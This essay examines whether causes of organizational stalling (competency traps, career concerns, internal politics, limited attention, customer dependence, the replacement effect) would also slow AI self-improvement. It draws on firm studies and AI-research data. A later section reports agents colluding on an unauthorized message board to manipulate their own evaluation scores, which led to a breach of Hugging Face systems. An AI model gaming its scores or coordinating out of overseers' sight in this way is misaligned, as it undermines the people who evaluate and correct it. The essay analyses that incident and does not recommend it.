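# Which causes of organizational competency traps would carry over to AI systems

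## Competency traps and the argument from firms

An organization is in a competency trap when it keeps using an inferior method because practice has made that method work better, for now, than a superior one it has hardly practised. The idea comes from research on organizational learning, which studies how organizations change what they do in response to experience. It bears on a dispute about AI. Some researchers expect that AI systems will one day improve AI systems, and that progress will then accelerate because each improvement will speed up the next. Sceptics answer that many things, including companies, already improve themselves, and none has accelerated in this way. The strength of that answer depends on whether companies stall because of the people who work there, because of how learning and investment work in general, or because of the customers and owners who pay.

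### What a competency trap is

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, described organizations as bundles of routines, by which they meant rules, procedures, strategies and technologies. An organization learns which routines to use and gets better at the ones it is using. A routine's results therefore depend on both how good it could be and how much the organization has practiced it, and managers who look only at the results cannot easily separate the two. A competency trap occurs when good results with an inferior procedure keep the organization's experience with a superior one "inadequate to make it rewarding to use".

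Software is one of their examples. Suppose an office's staff have produced the monthly accounts with the same program for ten years and need two hours for the job. A newer program would cut this to one hour after a few months of practice, but the first attempt takes five hours. The old program looks better after that attempt, so the staff go back to it, become a little faster with it, and never get the months of practice they would need to benefit from the new one.

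Practice can give an established method a very large advantage. Researchers who studied aircraft factories in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell with the number already built, roughly according to the formula Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ. Here C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is that of the nth, and a is a constant that measures how quickly the cost falls. If a is 0.32, every doubling of the total cuts the cost by about a fifth, and the thousandth unit costs about a ninth as much as the first. If the factory then tries a much better method, whose first unit costs half as much as the old method's first unit did, the new method will still look more than four times as expensive.

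Most specialization does no harm. If the method that an organization practises most also has the most potential, practice and potential both favour it. Levitt and March thought traps most likely where methods keep improving, because whatever an organization learned first is then usually worse than what came later. They also thought that a very large gap in potential tends to break the trap, so organizations are most likely to miss methods that are only moderately better. Settling quickly on whichever method looks best raises the risk of a trap, but learning quickly within a new method lowers it. Levitt and March offered the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as cases in which a whole society may have settled on something far from the best available.

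In this literature, exploitation means using and refining what is already known to work, and exploration means trying what might work better. A competency trap is a case of too much exploitation, though each choice looks sensible from inside the organization.

### The innovator's dilemma

Firms can also stay with an old product for reasons that have little to do with practice. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) examined the makers of hard disk drives. Of the seventeen firms in the industry in 1976, all except IBM's disk drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. Another 129 firms entered during those years, and 109 of them failed.

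Christensen assembled the specifications of every disk drive model that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994. He found that incumbents, meaning firms already established in a market, led the way in every technology that gave existing customers more of what they wanted. He calls these technologies sustaining. Some were hard and expensive; IBM and its rivals, for example, each spent more than $100 million on one new type of recording head. The leaders were neither lazy nor technically behind, so Christensen's first guess, that technology had moved too fast for them, was wrong.

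Established drive makers were brought down by a small number of technologies that their existing customers did not want, which Christensen calls disruptive. In 1981 the typical 8-inch drive, which minicomputer makers bought, held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte. The new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte and took about five times as long to find data. It was a bad product for minicomputer makers, but it was small and light, cost about $2,000 rather than $3,000, and suited the desktop computers then coming onto the market. Disruptive drives were generally not difficult to build, since engineers could mostly put them together from off-the-shelf parts. The innovator's dilemma is that a firm can fail by doing what good managers normally do, which is to listen to customers and invest in what they will want next.

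Competency traps and the innovator's dilemma are easy to confuse, because both end with a successful firm losing to something it could have adopted. A competency trap comes from how the firm learns, while the innovator's dilemma comes from which customers and profits guide the firm's decisions. If the office with the old accounting program became fully skilled with the new one overnight, it would switch the next morning. A maker of 8-inch drives would be no better off if it became fully skilled at making the smaller drives, because its customers would still have no use for them. This difference matters when an AI system takes the place of the firm, because a system that learns new skills very fast might escape the office's problem and still have the drive maker's.

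### The argument from firms

The sceptics dispute the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of these sceptics, describes it as the hypothesis that artificial agents will become able to improve their own intelligence, that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster, and that they will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. The underlying process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and it need not end in an explosion. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" whether humans still do nearly all the work or AI does all of it, and he includes processes that only speed progress up by some multiple or that soon fizzle out.

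The argument from firms predicts the fizzle. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Companies improve their own ability to improve. They pay for better tools, training and research, and they use the results in the next round of improvements.
2. Companies nevertheless do not accelerate without limit. Sooner or later they stall or decay.
3. The causes that make companies stall would also act on AI systems that improve themselves.
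4. AI self-improvement should therefore stall too.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, made a general version of this argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes at length. Chollet argued that we don't have to speculate about what happens when a system begins to improve itself, because "most systems are recursively self-improving" already. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has more military means to expand, and money makes more money. Such systems, he wrote, "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens). His explanation was that when one part of a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks, and opposing forces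 arise in response. His main example was science, which he thought was possibly the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe. In his view, physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century.

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the argument that centers on companies, which are not among Chollet's examples. It appeared in blog posts from November 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing the business plan of UberTool, a firm that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The firm plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and reveal itself only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor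 that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

He then described the real team that he thought had come closest. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His group developed a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and email. The group had skill, foresight and an explicit plan to use its tools to build better ones, but it displaced nobody. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson used this example to challenge people who expect a small group of AI minds, or a single one, to improve itself rapidly and take over: "what makes that scenario reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not?"

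Hanson's claim is narrower than Chollet's, because he did not hold that self-improvement always levels off. He allowed that up to three "storms" of mutually improving tools in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy, but he doubted that one small team could have such a storm to itself.

Comparing AI systems to companies is appealing because a company is already, in a sense, a thinking system larger than any one person. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any present human group.

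### Why the third step carries the weight

Few people would dispute the first step if it means only that firms use their improvements to make further improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who debated Hanson and wrote the reply to Chollet, accepts that the world is full of such loops but objects that some run much faster than others.

The second step is fairly well supported for single firms but much weaker for anything larger. Christensen records that the amount of data the disk drive industry could fit on a square inch of disk kept rising by about 35 per cent a year while nearly all the original manufacturers disappeared. Yudkowsky makes a similar point against Chollet, citing the world economy as a self-improving process whose growth has not levelled off.

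A sceptic can avoid this objection by talking only about companies. But if industries and whole economies keep improving while the firms inside them stall, self-improvement cannot be what causes the stalling. The cause must be some feature of firms, and the sceptic then has to show that an AI system would share it. This is the third step, and the analogy alone is not enough to establish it. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky disagrees at this step. He broadly accepts Chollet's picture of recent science but attributes the slowness to human bureaucracies, a cause he would not expect to find in a single unified agent.

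Engelbart's team is a small example of this difficulty, because what its history implies for AI depends on which explanation is right. One explanation is that the team lost its funding. Hanson preferred another, that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If funding was the cause, the question for AI is who pays for a system and how patient they are. If Hanson was right, the question is whether a large number of AI systems could produce the small insights by themselves.

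A cause might also affect AI systems more weakly than it affects companies, in which case it would slow the process without stopping it.

### How much AI research AI systems already do

A full research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. By late 2026, AI systems do a good part of that work. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

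OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46 per cent without human intervention in October, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

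AI agents contribute least to deciding what a research organization should do. In the figures that OpenAI published in September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and chose whether to scale a system up. This complicates the comparison with firms, because for now AI that improves AI does so inside a company, with managers, customers and investors. A cause of stalling that could not affect the software itself might still affect it through the people who direct it.

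### Sorting the causes

The causes of stalling fall into three kinds. A human-specific cause depends on facts about people, such as careers, rivalry or limited working hours. For example, Levitt and March mention that firms promote managers who have done well, which gives top executives a partly unfounded confidence in their control over risk. A structural cause would affect any system that learns from its own choices or builds on past investment. A market or owner cause comes from who pays for a system and who profits from it, and it applies no matter who does the work. The drive makers' dependence on minicomputer customers and Engelbart's loss of funding are both causes of this third kind.

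It is not always obvious whether a cause lies in the workers or in the organization. The benefits of practice, for example, seem to lie more in the organization, so a competency trap could remain after the staff leave. Most of the studies that Levitt and March reviewed found that a factory's total past output did more to lower its costs than growth in the experience of individual workers, and routines can survive considerable turnover in the people who carry them out.

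Three questions help to place a cause and to judge what it means for AI:

1. What fact does the cause depend on?
2. Does an AI system, or the developer that runs it, share that fact?
3. If so, would copying, resetting or running variants remove the cause, and at what cost?

A firm may decline because its founder grows old and nobody else understands the business. This cause depends on human ageing and on knowledge that one person cannot easily pass on. A developer can store an AI system and run it unchanged years later, so the system does not age as a founder does, and the inquiry can stop at the second question. Most causes of stalling are less simple, and for those much of the answer depends on the third question, because it concerns what people can do to software but not to a company.

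A fork is an exact copy of a system's state that then develops separately. A reset returns a system to an earlier saved state, or starts all or part of it afresh. For an AI model, the saved state is usually a checkpoint, a stored copy of the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Parallel variants are deliberately different versions that a developer runs at the same time and compares. A company can imitate all three only roughly, for instance by opening a second division or bringing in new management, and it can never return its staff to their state of five years ago. For an AI developer, all three are technically routine, but they use computing power, which OpenAI already counts among the limits on its research.

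## Careers, internal politics and limited managerial attention

An engineering firm that designed equipment for removing fat and water from wet biological material once had as much as 80 per cent of the world market for beet-sugar presses. Then a foreign competitor brought out presses that important customers thought were better and cheaper. The firm needed eight years to respond effectively, and by then its share had fallen to 25 per cent. Askvik and Espedal, in *The Success Trap in Organizational Learning*, pieced together what had gone wrong from interviews and company records. ("Success trap" is another name for a competency trap.)

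The firm had the facts it needed, including data on the competitor's machines and on its own falling sales. The competitor had only improved a technology that the firm had developed. The head of the beet-sugar sales division understood the problem but could not persuade the top leader or the head of development, who blamed poor selling. Managers in the firm's newer businesses also saw what was happening, but they kept quiet because they wanted the same development engineers that the beet-sugar division needed and feared they would lose their share in an open discussion. "I preferred to be an audience", one of them told the researchers. The top leader liked entering new markets and paid little attention to an old one. Nothing changed until the firm had reorganized and found a new leader.

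Askvik and Espedal picked this case from twenty they had studied in five organizations, and saw it as a success trap only when they went back to it later, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. But it does show that a firm can stay with an inferior product for reasons that have little to do with practice. Managers had positions to protect, divisions competed for resources, and the leader had limited time. Each of these causes depends on conditions that AI agents might also meet, even though all three look specific to humans.

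### Careers

Managers sometimes avoid risky but profitable investments because a failure would damage their careers, a motive economists call career concerns. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) credit this argument to Bengt Holmstrom.

Suppose a manager's superiors think there is an even chance that the manager is talented. Talented managers succeed with 80 per cent of their projects and untalented ones with 40 per cent, so this manager's next project has a 60 per cent chance of success. Success will raise the superiors' estimate of the chance that the manager is talented to two-thirds, and failure will lower it to a quarter. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, the same as the original estimate. This holds for any other numbers, because sensible superiors cannot expect their estimate to rise or fall on average.

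If pay depends on reputation, the project is a gamble that gains the manager nothing on average. A manager who dislikes risk does better by reporting that no worthwhile project turned up, however much the firm would have earned. If the manager has to run something, the safest choice is a project whose outcome depends mostly on luck, because its failure will reveal little about the manager's talent. An unfamiliar method is usually risky for the manager, because everybody will remember who proposed it.

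The problem gets worse if only the manager knows how promising a project is. Superiors will assume that anyone who goes ahead had good odds, so they will treat a failure as strong evidence against the manager. Managers whose odds are only fair will hold back. The projects that go ahead will then look even more promising, so failure will be more damaging and the next group of managers will hold back too. In a simple model of this kind, managers end up investing in nothing, even if they do not mind risk.

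Career concerns can also make managers too eager to invest. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, worked out the best wage contract for a manager whose superiors are still learning about the manager's talent. Like an option, the contract raises pay when the manager's reputation rises and protects pay when it falls. Under that contract, managers want to invest too much, and the firm often has to ration their capital. Whether career concerns make a firm too cautious therefore depends partly on how it pays its managers.

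Career concerns would largely disappear among AI workers. They arise only when a manager has a personal stake that outlasts the project and others are unsure how able that manager is. An AI agent that runs an experiment has no salary and no prospect of a better job elsewhere, and it often stops running when the task ends. A developer can also test a model on thousands of problems, and every copy of the model has the same underlying ability, so no copy has an individual reputation to protect.

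*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an incentive structure to AI agents without assuming that they have human motives. According to the paper, the objectives people give an agent and the criteria they use to score it can shape its behaviour much as rewards and penalties shape an employee's. A training process that rewards visible success and penalizes failed experiments could produce agents that prefer safe experiments. If somebody noticed the problem, the developer could correct it by changing what the process rewards, which is easier than changing what an ambitious manager wants.

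### Internal politics

Milgrom and Roberts argue that large firms incur losses because a head office with the power to intervene in its divisions can do so wrongly, and because the people below it will try to affect how it uses this power. They call these losses influence costs, and use them to explain why there is a limit to how big a firm can profitably grow. Without such losses, a head office could let its divisions run themselves and step in only where this would help. The large firm would then do at least as well as the same divisions would as separate companies, however big it grew.

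Employees waste effort polishing their credentials, finding out what is on the agenda, and deciding what to tell their superiors and what to leave out. The firm also loses when superiors make bad decisions based on what they hear. A firm can protect itself with rules, such as promoting on seniority or keeping the people affected by a decision out of the discussion, but then it will promote some of the wrong people and miss some useful information.

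Milgrom and Roberts explain why managers cannot credibly promise to ignore all lobbying, which would be an obvious remedy. A manager might announce that the most productive worker will get the next promotion, but then want to promote someone else who has better training and suits the job better. Workers foresee this, so they spend time on their credentials that they could have spent on their work. Managers also need information that only interested parties have. The US Congress has to rely on the armed forces to learn what they need, and it cannot separate real concerns about security from rivalry between the services and the ambitions of individual officers.

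One of their examples is Houston Oil and Minerals, which the conglomerate Tenneco bought in late 1980 and meant to run as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said the company now had to "ensure internal equity" and apply one standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a distinct unit.

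Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, explain how politics of this kind can come to favour old methods. Success tends to bring the managers associated with it to power, and they tend to keep that power after the success ends. People who built their careers on the old method then decide what happens to the new one, and often they also supply the information for that decision. In the beet-sugar case, the head of development judged a complaint about machines that the development department had designed.

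Influence costs arise only when a decision-maker has discretion, other parties know things the decision-maker does not, and those parties' goals differ from what the organization needs. Teams of AI agents commonly meet the first two conditions. A coordinating agent may decide what to do next based on reports from other agents, and the agent that ran an experiment has access to details that its report leaves out.

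Whether AI agents have conflicting goals depends on the developer. Copies of a model that all work towards one goal have no departments to defend and no promotions to win. But if the developer scores one agent on speed and another on reliability, they have different goals, and each may report selectively. An agent's failure resembles office politics only if the agent harms the whole system by pursuing its own goals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this failing competently and distinguishes it from failing incompetently, which happens when an agent is unreliable.

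Lingering power should matter less in AI systems, because a developer can replace a coordinating agent overnight without any faction inside the system losing status. The developer's own staff may still resist the change if they built their reputations on the old system.

### Attention

Firms also miss good alternatives because nobody with the authority to act is looking at them. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) builds a theory of the firm on this observation, drawing on Herbert Simon's work from the 1940s. Decision-makers can attend to only a few issues and possible responses at a time, and what they do depends on which ones they notice. That in turn depends on their situation, which the firm's rules, resources and relationships largely determine.

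Ocasio cites experiments on littering to support the point about situations. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least where a single piece of litter drew their attention to the rule against littering. Small features of the surroundings changed what people did, apparently by changing what they had in mind. In a firm, the surroundings include weekly meetings, standard reports and the list of projects that need approval.

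Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, traced how such surroundings can hide a new product design from the engineers best qualified to understand it. They studied innovations that change how the parts of a product work together while leaving the parts mostly unchanged. A portable fan is one such innovation for a maker of large ceiling fans. It still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but its small size changes how they affect one another.

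Once an industry has settled on a design, a firm organizes itself around it. A fan maker, for example, sets up a motor group and a blade group, which meet to discuss the known interactions between motors and blades. Engineers also learn what they can ignore. Those who design the controls may need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials. Henderson and Clark call these arrangements communication channels and information filters. They save a lot of time, and people eventually stop thinking about them. When the parts begin to interact in a new way, the groups keep discussing the old interactions instead of the new ones.

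The evidence came from photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. Henderson and Clark spent two years gathering the sales and development costs of every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and they interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four changes of product architecture, while the basic technology stayed much the same. Each time, the established leader failed to make the transition and a new entrant took over. Perkin-Elmer had 78 per cent of sales of one generation of machines and 10 per cent of the next. GCA led that next generation with 55 per cent, but had 12 per cent of the one after it, when Nikon had 70 per cent. (The figures for this last generation were provisional, because the machines had only recently come onto the market.) In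 nearly every case the established firm had invested heavily in the new generation.

One of these firms, Kasper Instruments, supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. A contact aligner presses the mask against the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner avoids this by leaving a small gap. The quality of the pattern it prints therefore depends on how accurately the gap is set, which hardly matters in a contact aligner because the gap-setting mechanism is used only while the operator lines up the mask. Kasper's engineers nevertheless treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of their existing product and modified the old mechanism only slightly.

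When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed the customers' wafer processing, because it believed that processing errors had caused most of the trouble with its contact machines. Then Canon brought out a much better proximity aligner. A Kasper team judged it by the criteria they used for their own machines and concluded that it was "merely a copy". The team overlooked Canon's redesign of the gap mechanism because they did not think the mechanism was important. Kasper's sales declined steadily until it left the industry in 1981.

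Henderson and Clark acknowledge that Kasper had other troubles, including a weak automatic alignment system and several changes of top management. Interviews conducted years later can also make a failure look more orderly than it was. But a single firm's bad luck would not explain why the failure of recognition recurred in all four transitions, or why GCA's staff later repeated Kasper's mistake when they dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy of their own.

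Whether the scarcity of managers' time carries over to AI is a separate question from whether the filtering of information does. The scarcity of time depends heavily on human limits. A human leader cannot read every report, and hiring a second leader does not double the first one's attention. A developer, however, can run many copies of a coordinating agent, so the number of reports the system can read depends mainly on how much computing power the developer will pay for.

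Filtering would carry over to AI systems. Any large system that divides up its work must pass on less than everything, and it will usually choose what to pass on according to what mattered before. An agent filters when it sends its coordinator a summary of an experiment. If its instructions list the measurements that mattered for the last model design, the summary may omit one that the next design depends on. A developer can at least store the complete record and have another agent reread it, though a person or agent must first suspect that the summary left out something important. No one at Kasper could recover observations that the team had never made.

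### A firm staffed by copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, gives the most hopeful account of AI organizations. It attributes most of these problems to employing many different people. Patel imagines a company in which AI systems do everything, including management. Copies of the chief executive would replace the middle managers, oversee every product and review every change to the software. A central version would absorb what all the copies had learned. Patel argues that employees in such a firm would no longer pursue aims other than the company's profit. He is describing future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and he gives himself only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

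The difficulty that Patel thinks would vanish is what economists call a principal-agent problem. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different aims and usually knows more. An owner who relies on a manager faces this problem, as does a manager who relies on an employee.

Copying an AI system would remove many differences between workers, but it would not ensure that any of them served the owner. If the original system had learned a slightly wrong version of the owner's goal, every copy would share the error, and no colleague with a different view could object. A firm of copies would have less internal rivalry than the beet-sugar firm, but it might also have fewer workers like that firm's head of beet-sugar sales.

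Patel accepts that the conflict between the firm and its shareholders would get worse. The AI managers would know everything that happens in the company, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. In Milgrom and Roberts's terms, most of the private information would be on the managers' side of a single boundary between them and the shareholders, who would be in the position of Congress when it asks the armed forces what they need. The shareholders could still judge from profits whether the firm is doing well, but not whether it has passed over a better method.

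### How teams of AI agents fail

Today's AI teams lack the near-perfect communication that Patel describes. In the best-known study of their failures, Cemri and colleagues (2025) found 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the study's data as more than 1,600 annotated records of AI teams at work, from seven widely used software frameworks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the three groups as poor design (such as ambiguous instructions and unclear roles), breakdowns between agents (including conflicting objectives and agents that work from different versions of the facts), and inadequate checking of results.

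Most of these failures also occur in badly run offices, but the agents had no careers to advance, so unclear roles and unchecked work can evidently cause trouble without ambition or jealousy. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to remove all the failures, because a badly structured organization can fail even when its members are highly capable. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reviews what appears to be an earlier version of the study, which covered 150 tasks in five frameworks. The researchers tried clearer role definitions and better coordination, but these alone did not solve the problem.

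Those records come from models that are old by late-2026 standards, so the frequency of each failure has probably changed. Researchers are still classifying such failures, though. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) allows several labels per failure because several causes often interact.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites 2025 research which found that when several models debate a question, pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. This resembles the silence in the beet-sugar firm, although the managers there had something to lose by speaking, while a model in a debate has no budget to protect. AI teams may therefore fail to discuss problems openly even if they have no private interests.

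A developer can sometimes avoid the trouble by using a single agent instead of a team. Xu and colleagues (2026), cited in the same paper, found that a single agent with the same tools and information often did as well as a team or better, at much lower cost. Human organizations rarely have this option, since one person cannot do the work of fifty. But a single agent given every report may still miss the important one, because a model can use only a limited amount of text at once and does not use all of it equally well. *The Six Sigma Agent* lists "context pollution", in which distracting material in an agent's surroundings corrupts its reasoning, among the recurrent failures of AI agents.

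AI systems can also reproduce managers' reluctance to abandon a failing project, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *CogBias* (2026) reports a finding by Malberg and colleagues (2024) that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the description mentioned money already spent, even where stopping had the higher expected value. Human managers may escalate to protect their reputations, but the models had no reputation at stake, so the behaviour can occur without a career motive. The models may have picked it up from human writing. The result concerns advice from models that are now two years old, and it does not show that a current research agent would persist with its own failing experiment.

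The clearest case of agents working on their evaluation instead of their task dates from July 2026. According to Barres and colleagues, about 1,200 AI agents used an unauthorized message board to work together on manipulating their own scores. The attempt led to a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This fits the pattern Milgrom and Roberts described, in which effort goes into changing a judgement instead of into the work being judged, although no promotion or salary was involved. The agents seem to have cooperated well enough to do serious damage. The conflict was between the agents and the people responsible for them, which is where Patel expects conflict to grow.

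Standard tests of AI systems provide little evidence of how common any of this is. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks, or sets of tasks for scoring AI models, and checked whether the creators of each claimed to include any of six features of work in organizations, such as divided authority or conflicting incentives. Only 118 (23 per cent) met this test, and work with colleagues was almost absent. The share has risen from one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which sells evaluation and training data to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in new kinds of test. Even so, a model's high score in mathematics or programming is weak evidence that a thousand copies of it would run a research programme well.

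### The people who remain

For now, AI research agents work inside companies that people run. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that this will slow AI self-improvement. Computing power for research is extremely expensive, so research leaders have to decide which projects get it. Lambert expects politics over these decisions to continue however good the models become. He also doubts that any company will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power for unsupervised experiments.

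The beet-sugar firm's divisions similarly competed for development engineers, and the top leader's interests decided who got them. AI agents could make engineering labour plentiful, but the divisions of an AI company would then compete for computing power. A research leader who has staked a reputation on the current type of model would still have the same reason to favour it. Careers and politics would therefore still cause stalling in such a company, through the people who decide what work to do rather than the people who do it.

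A cause disappears only if it no longer applies to anyone whose decisions matter. If one AI system ran both the fish-meal and beet-sugar businesses with a single goal, the rivalry between their managers would be gone. But if a human executive still divided the budget between the businesses, the executive's limited attention would remain a cause, and it might matter more than before because the AI system would produce far more proposals than the managers did.

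Human supervision of AI agents has the same limit. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents at once, but few people could usefully direct 30 or 40, and fewer still could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. He compares the use of many agents to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction f of a job can run N times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/N) times faster. So if people must still do a tenth of the work, such as review, at their old speed, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, even if the AI systems finish their part instantly.

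This limits the speed of research, but the sceptic's argument from firms requires research to stall, and a process that runs ten times faster has not stalled. The limit also rises as people hand over more of the work. If their share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to a hundred. Lambert calls the contest over resources a minor source of friction and thinks it matters mainly as an objection to the idea of a sudden takeoff that no human controls.

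Owners partly choose how long the limit lasts. They can let AI systems review one another's work and allocate computing power, and a competitor that does so first will put pressure on the others to follow. But each decision that people hand over widens the gap in knowledge that Patel describes, and the agents in the July incident were already trying to influence how people scored them. Owners who keep human review accept slower research and the reviewers' biases, but without it they have to trust reports from systems whose work no person has checked.

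## Dependence on customers and protection of existing profits

A firm whose workers had no careers to protect and no reason to hide bad news would still need money, and most firms get it from customers. The need for this money can keep a successful firm selling an old product in two ways. Customers can influence which projects the firm pays for, so that it never builds a technology they do not want. Or the firm may see that a new product would sell, but hold it back because it would take sales from a profitable existing one. A firm can have either problem without the other, although people often conflate them.

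### How customers steer investment

Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, used the disk drive industry to explain how customers shape a firm's budget. People inside the firm support projects aimed at powerful customers, and those projects then get money and engineers. Projects that have no customers yet "languish for lack of impetus and resources".

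This happened at Seagate Technology, which sold 5.25-inch drives to makers of desktop computers. According to Christensen, Seagate's engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes by early 1985, two years before a new company, Conner Peripherals, began shipping its own. Seagate's marketers showed the prototypes to existing customers such as IBM, who wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines. The 3.5-inch drive held only 20 megabytes and cost more per megabyte. The program manager lowered the sales forecast, and the executives cancelled the project because the same engineering effort would bring in more revenue on 5.25-inch drives.

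The executives had judged their own customers correctly. Small, rugged drives were valued mostly by makers of portable computers, and Seagate did not sell to them. Conner took in $113 million in its first year, nearly all of it from Compaq. By the time Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, the industry had already sold nearly $750 million worth of them.

The next change in drive size is good evidence that customers determined which new drives the established firms pursued. In 1989 a new firm, Prairietek, announced a 2.5-inch drive. Makers of 3.5-inch drives followed quickly, and one of them, Conner, had 95 per cent of the 2.5-inch market by the end of 1990. Again the new drive was smaller and held less than the old one, but this time the established firms' customers made laptops and wanted it. If a general reluctance to change had held back the makers of 5.25-inch drives,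 it should have held back these firms too.

Christensen deals separately with the fear of cannibalization, which is the fear that a firm's new product will take sales from its old one. A drive for portable computers need not take any sales from drives for desktop computers. But Seagate waited until 3.5-inch drives were good enough for desktops and then sold them to its existing customers, often mounted in frames that fit the space for a 5.25-inch drive. By then, the small drives probably did replace larger ones.

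### The replacement effect

Existing profits can also give a firm a reason to hold back a product that its customers would buy. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect. As Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, a firm's incentive to innovate is its profit if it innovates minus its profit if it does not. A firm that already profits from an old product must subtract that profit, which reduces its incentive to replace the product.

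Suppose an incumbent's product earns 80 a year, and a new product would earn 100 and make the old one worthless. The incumbent would gain 20 a year from the new product, while an entrant with no existing product would gain 100. If development costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the entrant will go ahead. The incumbent has judged the new product correctly and has the skill to make it, so it is not in a competency trap.

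The effect is weaker when the old product earns less. If competitors have already cut its profit to 10, the incumbent gains 90 from the new one. The effect can also disappear if the old product is still worth selling beside the new one. Gilbert describes how a monopolist can use both products to charge different buyers different prices. If this raised its total profit to 150, it would gain 70, and an entrant that had to compete with the old product might earn less than 70. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a theoretical paper on monopoly and competition, confirms that Arrow's ranking can reverse in such cases.

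### Getting there before a rival

The example so far assumes that the incumbent's profit of 80 is safe. If a rival is going to release the new product anyway, the incumbent will lose that profit whatever it does, so it has a motive to release the product first. Economists call this preemption.

Let p be the chance that a rival will launch the new product if the incumbent does not. The incumbent can expect 80(1 − p) from staying as it is, so its gain from innovating first is 100 − 80(1 − p), or 20 + 80p. That gain is 20 if there is no threat of a rival, 60 if the chance of a rival is even, and 100, the same as an entrant's, if a rival is certain. If development costs 50, the incumbent will invest if it thinks the chance of a rival is above 37.5 per cent.

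An incumbent can even have a stronger incentive than an entrant to develop a new product if the old product would survive the competition. Suppose the entrant would earn 50 from the new product and leave the incumbent 30 from the old one. If the incumbent gets the new product first, it keeps the whole market and earns 100, so being first is worth 70 to the incumbent and only 50 to the entrant. Gilbert made this argument with David Newbery in 1982. They assumed that the firm that spends the most on research is certain to get the patent.

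Other economists showed how much depends on such assumptions. Jennifer Reinganum found that if nobody can be sure whose research will succeed, and the invention would make the old product obsolete, the incumbent again invests less than its challenger. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that because firms can sell patents, entrants who are better at research would always win the race. *Disruptive Timing* presents a model in which an entrant can make the incumbent switch later, or not at all, by timing its move well. So theory alone cannot settle whether incumbents will be slower than entrants.

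### Measuring the motives in disk drives

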